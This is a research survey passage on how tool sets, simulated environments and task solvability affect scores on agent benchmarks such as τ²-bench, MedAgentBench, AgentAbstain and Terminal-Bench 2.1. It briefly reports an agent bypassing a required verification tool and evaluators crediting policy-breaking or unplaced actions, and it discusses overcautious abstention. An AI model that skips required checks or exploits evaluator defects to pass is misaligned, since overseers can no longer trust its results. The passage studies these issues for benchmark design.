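The clearest evidence on tool sets comes from experiments that give a model the same tasks with different lists of tools. Elder and colleagues did this with their REST questions, each of which needs one function from a list of 61 to 156, depending on the database. They removed functions at random but always kept the right one. Their best agent, based on GPT-4o, completed 50 percent of the questions with the full list and 71 percent with a tenth of it.

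Even with 6 to 15 functions to choose from, the agent failed 29 percent of the questions, and most of those failures probably have little to do with the size of the list. The 21-point gain is also hard to attribute to one cause, because random removal both shortens the prompt and gives each near-duplicate of the right function only about a one in ten chance of staying on the list.

*ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of distractor functions separately from their similarity to the functions a problem needs. Its roughly 12,000 Python functions were made from the steps of worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each problem comes with the functions it needs, with those functions plus 5 to 50 distractors, or with distractors alone. There are five levels of similarity, and each longer list of distractors contains the shorter ones. The table gives results for five distractors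 from the same area of mathematics, along with the share of problems on which the model called any tool.

| Model | Accuracy, needed tools only | Accuracy, distractors added | Accuracy, distractors only | Calls a tool, needed tools only | Calls a tool, distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 66% | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% | 86% | 67% |
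| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 89% | 69% |

Accuracy barely moves because the models can often do the mathematics themselves. GPT-5's 99 percent accuracy is almost no evidence about its tool use, since it solved nearly every problem without calling a tool. Claude 4.6 also kept its accuracy when the needed tools were removed, but it called tools on 15 percent of the problems instead of 66 percent. It evidently made fewer calls because the remaining tools were of little use, and only the call record shows this adjustment. Llama3-8B, a weaker model, still called tools on 93 percent of the problems and solved 8 percent.

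Some models did worse when the distractors were more similar to the needed tools. Of the problems it had solved earlier, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 94 percent when the distractors came from other areas of mathematics and 87 percent when they most resembled the needed tools. GPT-4o-mini still solved about 90 percent at every level of similarity. The number of distractors had no consistent effect on GPT-4o-mini either. On problems of five dependent steps with the most similar distractors, it scored 65 percent with five distractors and 68 percent with 50.

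Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, giving agents the tools of several benchmarks at once. Their General AgentBench has 496 tasks drawn from seven benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. All ten models averaged lower scores with the combined tools than with each benchmark's own, with relative drops of 7 to 31 percent. On the τ²-Bench tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 60 to 32 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 49 to 48.

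Extra tools can give an agent a shortcut as well as distract it, and some scores rose when agents had all the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 16 to 23 percent on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, and several models gained on another search benchmark. Li and colleagues found that these agents had used tools from other benchmarks. In one case, an agent with only web search took six turns to find a language model and learned little about it, while an agent with all the tools queried the catalogue of models directly.

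### Tool count and prompt length

Every added tool also lengthens the prompt, and long prompts can cause problems of their own. The length added per tool varies widely. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), 200 tools took about 47,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), or 235 each. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case in which 58 tools took about 55,000, or nearly 950 each. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) estimates that 600 to 800 tools fill a million-token context window (the most text a model can take in), or at least 1,250 each. At those rates, a list of 100 tools could take anywhere from about 24,000 tokens to well over 100,000.

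When a tool set is extremely large, the length of its schemas alone decides the result. The Qwen agent in *Beyond Plain MCP* completed nine of ten tasks with 42 tools and nine with 200. With 2,000 tools it completed none because the schemas no longer fitted in its context window, so that score doesn't measure its ability to select tools.

Below that limit, the evidence suggests that length is not the main cause. Li and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on General AgentBench's tool-use tasks while cutting the tool list from 42,000 tokens to 24,000. They shortened the descriptions, then deleted them, then removed tools that no successful episode had used. The score stayed between 34.8 and 35.9 percent.

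They attribute much of the loss on τ²-Bench to confusion instead, because about 40 percent of the model's calls there went to other benchmarks' tools. On the coding tasks, where fewer than 10 percent of calls did, they consider length the likelier cause. The shortening test only partly supports this account. Its last step removed irrelevant tools, which should have reduced confusion too, yet the score didn't rise. Deleting the descriptions may have cancelled out any gain.

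*TSCG* (Sakizli, 2026) separates the effect of a schema's format from the effect of its length. TSCG is a program that converts JSON schemas into compact text. Each model attempted 20 tasks three times. In the scores below, choosing the right tool counts for 60 percent and getting its arguments right counts for 40 percent. The last column gives the score for the better of two versions of the compact text.

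| Model | 10 tools | 20 tools | 50 tools | 50 tools, compact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69% | 50% | 24% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 85% | 85% | 98% |
| Qwen3 14B | 95% | 90% | 95% | 95% |

The last column shows that Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B can choose among 50 tools, though they seem unable to in the first three. The shorter prompt doesn't explain the improvement, because in a further test both models did 7 to 9 points better with uncompressed text than with compact text. They couldn't handle a long list in the original format. Sakizli's tables label that format inconsistently, sometimes as JSON pasted into the prompt as text, so it isn't clear which feature caused the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, scored between 68 and 77 percent with 43 to 100 tools and showed no downward trend.

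Shorter lists can still help a strong model. In a test by Repantis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1 percent of the time from a fixed shortlist of five and 93.1 percent from lists whose length varied with the request. The gap was widest when the search system had found the right tool but not ranked it first, with 61 percent accuracy for the fixed shortlist and 77 percent for the variable lists. Five schemas take up little of a context window, so the model was likely choosing plausible but wrong tools from the list.

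### How MCP benchmarks choose the tools

Benchmarks built on MCP servers differ in which tools they show the agent, even though they could all draw on the same supply. In MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues add plausible distractors to each task's list because results from an earlier benchmark, MCP-Universe, had shown that unfamiliar tools were a major difficulty. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) adds ten distractors and takes them first from the server that provides the needed tools, which makes near-duplicates more likely. General AgentBench shows every tool on every task. In *CoMemBench* (2026), the list changes during the task because the harness starts only the servers, out of 25, that the current step permits.

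Agents in LiveMCPBench have to search for their tools, so its scores depend on retrieval as well as selection. (They also depend on a judge model that isn't always stable.) An agent may again lack a tool it needs, this time because the search didn't return it. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, a retrieval step found 65 percent of the needed tools in a catalogue of 200 and 44 percent in one of 2,000.

The harness determines what happens after a failed search. At first, the agent in *Beyond Plain MCP* could request more tools without limit, and some tasks ran to 23 calls and 900,000 tokens. The developers then had it retry with the full catalogue by writing code, and allowed at most two requests after that. With 2,000 tools, its success rate rose from 40 to 90 percent. The model and the ten tasks were the same, so the difference came from the recovery rules.

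### One benchmark name, several tool sets

Two scores on the same benchmark can measure different things. *GatewayBench* (2026) ran GPT-5.1 on MCP-Universe tasks through three gateways, programs that sit between an agent and its MCP servers and control how the tools appear. With 158 irrelevant tools in the pool, the model passed 52 percent of the tasks through one gateway and 35 percent through another. With 358, its pass rate rose to 54 percent through the first gateway and fell to 23 percent through the second. Through the third, which shows tools only when the agent looks for them, the pass rate stayed at about 44 percent.

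Shortening tool descriptions has a similar effect. In Sakizli's test on BFCL schemas, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85.7 percent with the original descriptions and 93.2 percent with the compact ones. The gap is uncertain because the test had only 20 tasks, but gaps of that size often separate adjacent models on a leaderboard.

Other harnesses filter the list before the model sees it. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) reports one such filter's results for six kinds of distractor. Success was 90.6 percent with near-duplicates and 88.6 percent with tools from unrelated domains, so near-duplicates were no harder. With the filter on, the score reflects both the filter and the model, so it can't show how well the model would choose by itself. To compare scores fairly, readers need to know at least how many tools the model saw, how many tokens they took, and whether any software shortened or filtered them.

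### Small sets or large ones

Small, hand-picked tool sets make failures easy to explain. Repantis and colleagues distinguish three questions about a failed call: whether the model saw the right tool, whether it chose that tool, and whether the call then worked. If the agent has only the tools it needs, the first two questions hardly arise. Small sets are also cheaper to run. Every call in General AgentBench includes the whole tool list, so Li and colleagues used only 50 of τ²-Bench's 278 tasks to limit the cost. They report a typical 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 points for those tasks.

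A small tool set can give away part of the solution, since a list of three functions that are all needed is close to a plan. It can also favour a model that does worse when more tools are available. On the τ²-Bench tasks, GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 11 points when each had only that benchmark's tools, but trailed it by 16 when both had the full set. With 50 tasks neither gap is certain, though GPT-5's own fall of 28 points is too large to dismiss as noise. A company choosing a model for a general assistant would want the comparison with the full set, while one building an airline's service desk would want the comparison with only the benchmark's tools.

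Designers can get most of both benefits by running the same tasks twice, as Choi and colleagues did, first with only the needed tools and then with a large set that includes them. The first score measures how well the model uses the right tools, and the drop to the second measures how much performance suffers when the model also has to find them. The tasks must be ones the model can't solve without tools. Otherwise both scores will be high, as with GPT-5 on the mathematics problems, and neither will depend much on tool use.

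## Whether the tools do what their descriptions say

A tool may fail because the service behind it has shut down, or it may return a success message without making the change the message reports. An agent can then fail a task after a correct call or pass after a wrong one, so the result reflects the environment's behaviour more than the agent's.

### Services that change or disappear

ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, gave agents thousands of real online tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services. By early 2024 most of them no longer worked. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) made about 16,000 test calls, and only 44.4 percent succeeded. About a quarter of all the calls failed because of errors in how ToolBench had processed the tools' documentation.

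ToolLLaMA, a model trained on ToolBench's tools, originally passed 57 percent of one group of tasks, but only 34 percent when Guo and colleagues ran it again. Broken tools may not explain the whole drop, because GPT-3.5 lost only about 1 point and the model that judged the answers was inconsistent. Three runs of the same GPT-3.5 agent scored between 46.5 and 55 percent. To test the effect of the tools separately, Guo and colleagues disabled up to half of the working ones, and scores dropped considerably.

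StableToolBench answers each tool call in up to three steps. It first looks for a stored response to the same call. If there is none, it tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response based on the tool's documentation and up to five recorded calls. With this system in place, disabling half of the tools changed each agent's average score by less than 2 points.

Stable responses can still be wrong. The instructions required GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty and to write a meaningful answer even if the recorded calls had mostly failed. Suppose an agent looks up a hotel booking with a reference number it made up. A real service would return an error, but the simulator would probably return a plausible booking. If the judge accepts the agent's answer, the agent passes with a guessed reference number.

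In a follow-up by the same group, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models simulate tool responses, using a judge model to rate them from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 5.9 on calls that had succeeded in reality and 2.1 on calls that had failed. The group then trained a small model on about 95,000 requests and responses, including some 10,000 failed calls. On tools it hadn't seen in training, this model averaged 6.9 for successful calls and 8.3 for failed ones. Error messages are probably easier to learn because they vary less than real data.

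Websites change too, as they did for OSWorld's Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the changes lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 points. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28 percent, so the estimate is right only if UI-TARS would otherwise have passed all 13. In some of its failures, UI-TARS likely did what the user asked but the evaluator could no longer detect it.

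A working service can also refuse an agent's requests. One site in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, limited how often agents could contact it, which stopped some agents from completing their tasks. Unless the harness detects such an interruption, it records a failure by the agent. Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping the evaluation when a service becomes unavailable. In BFCL's web-search tasks, the same query may also return different results a month later because, according to EvalScope, the tasks use SerpAPI, a live search service.

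### Live and frozen environments

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues advise freezing the environment when the benchmark is released. But a frozen environment has to imitate the real service, and may leave out behaviour that agents would meet in practice.

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar, that run in isolated containers. The agent writes the same requests it would send to the real service, the harness redirects them to the copy, and every run starts from the same data. They checked the copies against the real services, but aimed to match them only on the kinds of request that the benchmark's 224 tasks need. An agent that tries an unusual approach could therefore get a response that the real service would not give.

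| Environment | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | MCP-Universe | Real behaviour | Can change between runs |
| Simulation by a language model | StableToolBench | Covers thousands of tools | Can invent data and hide errors |
| Simulation in ordinary code | τ-bench | Behaves the same on every run | Repeats any mistake in the code on every run |
| Copy of a real service | Agent-Diff | Real interface and fixed data | May differ from the service on untested requests |

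Mo and colleagues see MCP as a way to avoid the instability of real services, because it gives all tools a uniform interface. This interface helps when a developer changes how a service is called, since the MCP server can handle the change, but MCP can't keep the service online or stop its data from changing.

### Descriptions as contracts

Mistakes in a frozen environment are hard to notice because repeated runs give consistent results. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, looked for them by treating each tool's advertised text (its description and schema, the agent's instructions and the messages the tool returns) as a contract. They turned this contract into conditions that a program can check, such as which calls the tool should reject and what a successful call should change. For three of the four benchmarks in the audit, a checker ran each tool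 in a fresh environment and compared the data before and after the call. They checked the fourth, MedAgentBench, by reading its code.

They define six classes of defect:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Effect | The tool returns a success message, but the change never happens | MedAgentBench's medical orders |
| Unenforced Precondition | The tool accepts a call that its description rules out | τ²-bench's data refuel |
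| Ignored Argument | An argument that should matter has no effect on the data | AgentDojo's car rental, which doesn't store the end time |
| Partial Effect | Some of the expected changes happen and others don't | τ²-bench's flight cancellation, which doesn't free the seats |
| Invariant Break | A permitted series of calls leaves the data in a forbidden state | None |
| Reset Leak | Resetting the environment doesn't restore its original state | None |

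The main audit covered 34 tools that are supposed to change data and confirmed seven defects: one in MedAgentBench, two in τ²-bench, three in AgentDojo (which tests agents against malicious instructions) and one in MM-ToolSandbox (which tests tool use with images). Seven in 34 isn't an estimate of how common such defects are, because Bellibatlu and colleagues already knew that τ²-bench and MedAgentBench had defects when they chose those benchmarks, and they audited only some of the tools in the other two.

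They give a rate only for AgentDojo. After further audits covered all 25 of its data-changing tools, they found that at least five didn't match their descriptions. One of these cancels calendar events. According to its description, a cancelled event no longer appears in the calendar, but the tools that list events still return it. An agent that checked its work would have good reason to think the cancellation had failed.

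The true number of defects could be higher. The researchers found most of them by reading the code and used the checker mainly for confirmation. When they inserted 51 faults into real tools, the checker detected 11. It missed most of the others because no test call triggered them, so a tool that passes the checker may still be defective.

### Refuelling a suspended line

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a customer's line and bills the customer for it. Its description requires the line to be active and to belong to the customer, but the code that checks whether the line is active was commented out, so it did not run. Bellibatlu and colleagues called the function to add 40 GB to L1009, a suspended line belonging to customer C1003.

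| | Described behaviour | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | An error | "Successfully added 40.0 GB of data for line L1009 for $80.00" |
| Data added to the line | None | 40 GB |
| New charge | None | A draft bill for $80 |

They then tested whether the defect could change a verdict. They took 1,120 tasks whose reference solutions refuel an active line, and added a call to suspend the line just before the refuel and another to restore it afterwards. With the defective tool, the evaluator passed all 1,120 episodes. With the check back in place, the tool refused to add the data and the evaluator failed all 1,120. The evaluator checks whether the line has the extra data, so it gives credit for a purchase that the tool should have rejected.

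Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed every one of these episodes to trigger the defect, so the results don't show that it affects 1,120 tasks. None of the original reference solutions refuels a suspended line, and the researchers don't know how often real agents do. The tasks come from a file of 2,285 generated tasks, and the benchmark's published evaluation uses only about 114 of them.

The airline defect is even less likely to have changed a score. Booking a flight reduces the number of free seats, but `cancel_reservation` doesn't add them back. This matters if an agent books a flight and cancels it in the same episode, which no reference solution does. In six episodes constructed to include this sequence, the evaluator failed the agent with or without the tool repaired, because it compares the final database with the reference solution's and the extra booking alone made them differ.

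### A medical order that never reaches the record

MedAgentBench's defect affects the meaning of its scores more directly. The benchmark (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a simulated system of patient records, using 300 tasks written by physicians. Half only require the agent to look something up, and the other half can require it to record a measurement or order a test, referral or drug. The agent reads records with GET requests and changes them with POST requests.

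Suppose a patient's potassium level is 3.2, and the instructions are to order 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 below 3.5. The agent sends a GET request for the latest result, works out that the patient needs 30 units, and sends a POST request with the order. The harness checks only that the order is valid JSON, then replies that it accepted and executed the request. It never forwards the order to the record server, so the patient's record doesn't change.

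Jiang and colleagues chose this design, which they describe in their paper, because the server takes about 90 seconds to start and they would have had to restart it for each task if agents could change its data. The evaluator grades the order by finding the POST request in the conversation and checking its contents against a set of rules. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the evaluator uses the harness's success message as evidence that the request went through and never checks the patient's record for the order.

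The meaning of a pass therefore depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to write the correct order, the evaluator can judge it fairly, and writing the order is arguably the hardest part. If the task is to place the order, no agent has completed it, and every pass for an order is false. The published success rates on tasks of this kind, which ranged from 0 to 71 percent across 12 models, measure whether the agent wrote an acceptable request.

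The design can also put a careful agent at a disadvantage to one that trusts the success message. If the careful agent searches the patient's medication orders to confirm that its own is there, it will find nothing and might reasonably send the order again. A real server might also reject an order with a missing field and let the agent correct it, whereas this harness accepts any valid JSON, and the agent then fails at grading.

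Later work has kept the same environment. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) notes that a second version of MedAgentBench improved the agent's instructions and tools but not the environment, and reached 91 percent success with GPT-4.1. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) also uses MedAgentBench, but describes its judges as assessing proposed orders rather than completed actions. *PhysicianBench* (2026) shows that running a server that saves changes is feasible. It gives each task its own record server in an isolated container, and its tools can create medication orders, referrals and appointments.

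### When a simplification is harmless

Every simulated environment leaves something out, so an auditor has to distinguish simplifications from defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a simplification harmless if and only if the text available to the agent discloses it. MedAgentBench's harness collects orders for grading and doesn't add them to the record. The benchmark's paper explains this, but that doesn't count as disclosure because the agent never sees the paper. The maintainers could fix the problem by telling the agent what happens to its orders and making the success message match, without changing how the environment works.

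The rule is harder to apply to tools with vague descriptions. In τ²-bench, the airline function `update_reservation_flights` moves a customer to different flights without updating the number of free seats in the flight database, which `cancel_reservation` also fails to do. A comment in the code acknowledges this, but the agent can't see the comment. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't count the omission as a defect, because nothing the agent can see mentions such an update.

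The auditors do count `cancel_reservation` as defective, because a log message in its code says that it doesn't release the seats. The agent can't see that message either, so they put the defect in a lower tier and leave it out of their headline findings. Under a strict reading of the rule, neither function seems defective. Yet most people would expect a cancellation to free the seats, even if the description doesn't mention it. The rule therefore favours tools with short descriptions, which contain fewer claims to test, but it also means auditors don't have to guess what an agent would assume.

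Even a written description can be ambiguous. The telecom function `suspend_line` requires the agent to give a reason, which the function logs but doesn't store with the customer's data. Bellibatlu and colleagues couldn't settle whether the description implies that the function should store the reason, and didn't count the case among their seven defects.

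## Which tasks can be solved

An agent may have no way to do what the user asks, even when every tool works as described. Some benchmarks include these impossible tasks on purpose, to test whether the agent notices and abstains. Others include them by mistake and then fail agents for not completing them.

### What solvability depends on

A task is solvable if some permitted sequence of calls leads to what the user asked for, and the agent can find that sequence without guessing. This depends on the tool set, the state of the environment, the rules the agent must follow, and what the user will reveal if asked. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. The agent has a `cancel_reservation` function, the ticket is refundable, the policy lets agents refund such tickets, and the customer will give the booking number when asked. Changing any one of these can make the task unsolvable:

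| What changes | Why no solution remains |
|---|---|
| Tool set | No function on offer cancels bookings |
| State of the environment | The ticket is non-refundable |
| Rules | The policy leaves all refunds to human staff |
| What the user reveals | The customer has lost the booking number, and no tool can look it up |

Whether a task can be solved can depend on whether the benchmark lets the user reply. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, and each of its tasks is a single request. If the request leaves out the booking number, the agent can only ask for it and stop. In τ-bench, the simulated customer would answer, and the agent could then finish the task.

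Under the condition about guessing, a task doesn't count as solvable if the agent could succeed only by luck. In one AgentAbstain task, the user asks the agent to email "the patient's record" to someone, without naming the patient. One of the calls available to the agent would send the right record, but nothing the agent can read shows which patient the user means. The task is therefore unsolvable until the user specifies the patient. If the system held only one patient's record, the same request would be solvable.

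One successful run proves that a task is solvable, provided the agent kept to the rules and the evaluator was right to pass it. To prove that a task is unsolvable, the designer has to rule out every permitted route, including routes they never thought of. This is feasible when only one function can make the required change and the designer removes it, but it is much harder when the agent has a web browser or a command line.

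Failed runs are weak evidence that a task is impossible. An agent with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 36 percent chance of failing all of 20 independent attempts (0.95²⁰). Testing more models helps, but they may all share the same weakness.

### Eight reasons not to act

AgentAbstain divides the situations in which an agent should hold back into eight scenarios. The last column applies the definition above.

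| Scenario | Example | Can the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | Not until the user answers |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | Not until the user answers |
| Conflicting constraints | Book a flight out of Paris for the day the user goes there | No |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary details to the company's Slack channel | Yes, but it may be unwise |
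| Insufficient tools | Send a Slack message with only email tools | No |
| Tool failure | The third of four necessary tools always returns an error | No |
| Conflicting evidence | The user mentions a 2 pm meeting, but the calendar has it at 3 pm | Not until the user answers |
| Emergent risk | Clear a temporary folder whose files turn out to be marked "do not delete" | Yes, but it may be unwise |

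Only tasks with conflicting constraints, insufficient tools or tool failure are impossible whatever the user replies, and even for these the examples must be chosen carefully. Liu, Zhang and colleagues limit conflicting constraints to requests that could not be satisfied in any possible world. Their own example is odd but does not meet that definition, because a traveller can land in Paris in the morning and fly out in the evening. An agent could reasonably book the evening flight.

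In the high-stakes and emergent-risk scenarios, the tools can do what the user asked, but whether the agent should go ahead depends on rules that the task may not state. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios reflect conventions about what a reasonable agent does without further instructions, and that organisations often set the boundary with explicit policies. If the instructions required confirmation before any irreversible disclosure, the salary request would become an ordinary task in which the agent has to ask one extra question. Without such a rule, an agent that posts the salary details may fail because it is less cautious than the benchmark's designers, even though it understood the request.

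### How benchmarks build impossible tasks

The simplest method is to pair a request with functions that have nothing to do with it. Patil and colleagues list the ability to abstain among the things BFCL evaluates, and its irrelevance categories work this way. The model passes if it makes no call. BFCL's multi-turn section uses a subtler method, which is to take a solvable dialogue and withhold a function or a piece of information. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* gives the size of each category:

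| Category | Items | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 240 | Any function that fits the request |
| Live irrelevance | 882 | The same, in contributed requests |
| Missing function | 200 | A function the dialogue needs |
| Missing parameter | 200 | A value the user hasn't given |

Together these categories make up 1,522 of the 4,441 items in BFCL V3, or 34 percent. The opposite category, live relevance, in which the model should make a call, has only 18 items. In the two multi-turn categories, the missing function or value arrives in a later turn, so the whole dialogue is solvable. The model only has to recognise that it can't proceed yet, as with the order to buy an unnamed stock.

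A model can pass an irrelevance item without understanding why no function fits. *ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests that understanding more directly with 700 hand-annotated samples. The model first judges whether the given tools can solve the problem. It then plans a solution, and if the problem is unsolvable, it must work out which tools are missing and what they would need to do.

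The samples in ToolBeHonest (2024) cover three situations. In one, a necessary tool is missing. In another, a tool exists but its functions are too limited for the job. In the third, the model has access to a tool it should avoid, such as an operating system that could cause serious damage. The tools could do this third kind of task, but the rules make it impossible.

The best models of the time scored below 50 out of 100 on ToolBeHonest, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 45.3 and GPT-4o at 37.0. Zhang and colleagues traced most errors to models misjudging whether a task could be solved. The scores cover the whole benchmark, although Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite them as the rate at which models recognise unsolvable tasks. ToolBeHonest uses a written list of tools that the model never runs, so it can't include a tool that breaks during the task.

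*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) contains 1,749 examples, with 906 tools, in which the request lacks information or a tool is unavailable. All the models tested except Claude struggled to recognise what was missing. The study then let models interact with a person in real time. The person can supply missing information, so this changes which tasks can be solved as well as how well the models perform.

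AgentAbstain starts from a solvable task and changes one thing in the request, the data or the tools, so each impossible task is paired with a solvable one. To create a tool failure, for instance, it makes a necessary tool return an error whenever the agent calls it. Many of the impossible requests in τ-bench are ones that policy forbids, such as the change to a basic economy ticket.

### Four hard cases

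A task can still be solvable when one of its tools fails. Suppose the user wants an email forwarded, but `forward_email` always returns an error. If the agent can read the message and send its text with `send_email`, the user gets the same result. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore count a task as unsolvable only if the failed tool has no safe substitute. This is hard to check. Choi and colleagues found that distractor tools can sometimes partly replace a missing one, so removing the tools in the reference solution doesn't guarantee that a task is impossible. If the designer overlooks a substitute, an agent that uses it to complete the task is wrongly graded as failing.

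Some workarounds skip a step the agent was supposed to take. In one AgentAbstain episode, Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed a required verification tool by using another tool. Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure to abstain. That verdict is fair if the rules required verification by that particular tool, but if the tool was only one way of checking a fact, the agent did well to find another.

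Some tasks can be solved without tools because the model can work out the answer itself. If a user asks for the area of a triangle and the agent has only weather functions, it can still solve the task with no calls. GPT-5 did this on 99 percent of the mathematics problems in ToolMATH when it had only distractors. Such problems can test whether a model avoids useless calls, but not whether it recognises an impossible request. If the user wants a fact checked, such as whether a payment has arrived, the model needs a working tool. Without one, it may give the right answer by chance, but it has no grounds for it.

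**A missing argument with a sensible default.** BFCL's triangle function requires a base and a height, and takes an optional unit that defaults to "units". The answer key accepts a call that passes "units" or omits the argument. A request that doesn't mention the unit is therefore complete, and an agent that stops to ask about it is overcautious. A request without the height is incomplete, because the schema gives no default and any number would be a guess.

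Many cases fall between these two. If a user asks for a restaurant table without giving the number of guests, two is a plausible but unwritten default. The designer has to state the default in the schema or accept a question about the number as a correct response. A value may also be missing from the request but present in the environment, as when the user's profile lists a home address. AgentAbstain's formal condition for a missing parameter depends only on whether the request supplies it, so it could wrongly include values that the agent can look up.

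**Policy can forbid a request that the tool permits.** This happens with the non-refundable ticket if `cancel_reservation` works on it. The task is unsolvable under the definition, because no sequence of calls that policy allows leads to a cancellation. Under a definition based on tools alone, the task would count as solvable and a correct refusal would count as a failure.

Whether an agent can fulfill a request that conflicts with a rule depends on who made the rule. A customer can't waive an airline's policy by insisting, but the user of a personal assistant can waive their own preferences. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude requests such as "ignore the usual policy and send anyway" from their conflicting-constraints scenario. They argue that these requests express a coherent preference, and that counting them as conflicts would reward agents for refusing anything unusual. A benchmark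 that includes such requests should specify whether the user is allowed to change the rule.

### Impossible by mistake

τ-bench's airline tasks show how many errors a widely used benchmark can contain. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known issues. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26 and lists the kinds of defect that led to the exclusions. Not all of them make the user's request impossible. Some leave the request solvable but make it impossible for a correct agent to pass.

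| Defect | Can the agent do what the user wants? | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contains an error, such as the wrong passenger details | Yes | Making the same error |
| The answer key breaks the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy protects | No | Breaking the policy |
| The task description is ambiguous or incomplete | Only if the customer can clear it up | Choosing the reading in the answer key |
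| The request refers to a date in the past | No | Nothing the agent can do, if the key expects the action |

The second defect is the most damaging because an agent that follows the policy fails, while one that ignores it can pass.

The defective tasks have a large effect on scores. The 13 agents on Princeton's leaderboard for all 50 tasks average 44 percent, and the 13 on the leaderboard for the 26 sound tasks average 62 percent. No agent exceeded 59 percent on the full set, while the best reached 83 percent on the sound tasks. If the two leaderboards list the same agents, those agents passed about 25 percent of the defective tasks. Some of those passes may be genuine, since an agent can still interpret an ambiguous request as intended, but others could reward an agent for breaking the policy.

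Since Sierra's corrections in τ³-bench changed some of the airline tasks, an airline score means little without the version that produced it.

### The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1

Careful checking before release doesn't prevent such errors. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line. Its designers checked the tasks using human reviewers, language models and deliberate attempts at cheating, yet within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined these reports with records of agents' runs and an automated audit. They found that 28 tasks needed repair and released the corrected set as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

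Some of the 28 tasks had more than one defect. In 16, the instructions and the tests did not match. For example, one test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. Twelve tasks had broken after release because they relied on software packages, online services or web pages that had since changed. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory for even the reference solution to run reliably. Limits on time and memory therefore also help determine whether a task can be solved. Buchanan and colleagues now aim to give each task at least 1.5 times the resources that its reference solution and tests need.

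The table shows the share of runs that passed before and after the repairs, across all the agents they tested.

| Task | Defect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | Instructions and tests disagreed | 5% | 80% |
| `sam-cell-seg` | Instructions and tests disagreed | 0% | 53% |
| `install-windows-3.11` | Instructions and tests disagreed | 0% | 23% |
| `filter-js-from-html` | Instructions and tests disagreed; too few resources | 0% | 7% |
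| `overfull-hbox` | Broke after release | 53% | 37% |

Three of these tasks, which no agent had passed before, turned out to be solvable. Many of the old failures were probably valid solutions that the tests rejected. The pass rate on `overfull-hbox` fell because a broken installation had left the evaluator with nothing to compare the output against, so it passed work that the repaired version fails. Those earlier passes are therefore not evidence that the task can be solved.

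Across 19 agents, the repairs changed individual scores by up to 12 points and leaderboard positions by up to three places, but the overall ranking stayed much the same. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks are hard, so weak agents rarely solve them even when the tests are fair.

When a task's instructions don't match its tests, maintainers can change either one. In its own earlier corrections, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. They argue that describing the tests in the instructions gives away part of the solution, while relaxing the tests keeps the task as hard as its designer intended.

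### What automated audits find

Language models can now check many benchmarks for these defects cheaply. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, gave a model each task's instructions, reference solution, evaluator and environment, and prompted it to find contradictions between them. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, this method found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One task's instructions specified the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution used a different file. Another task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the evaluator searched the list for ordinary drug names. Experts had missed both defects in several rounds of review. An audit of 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15.

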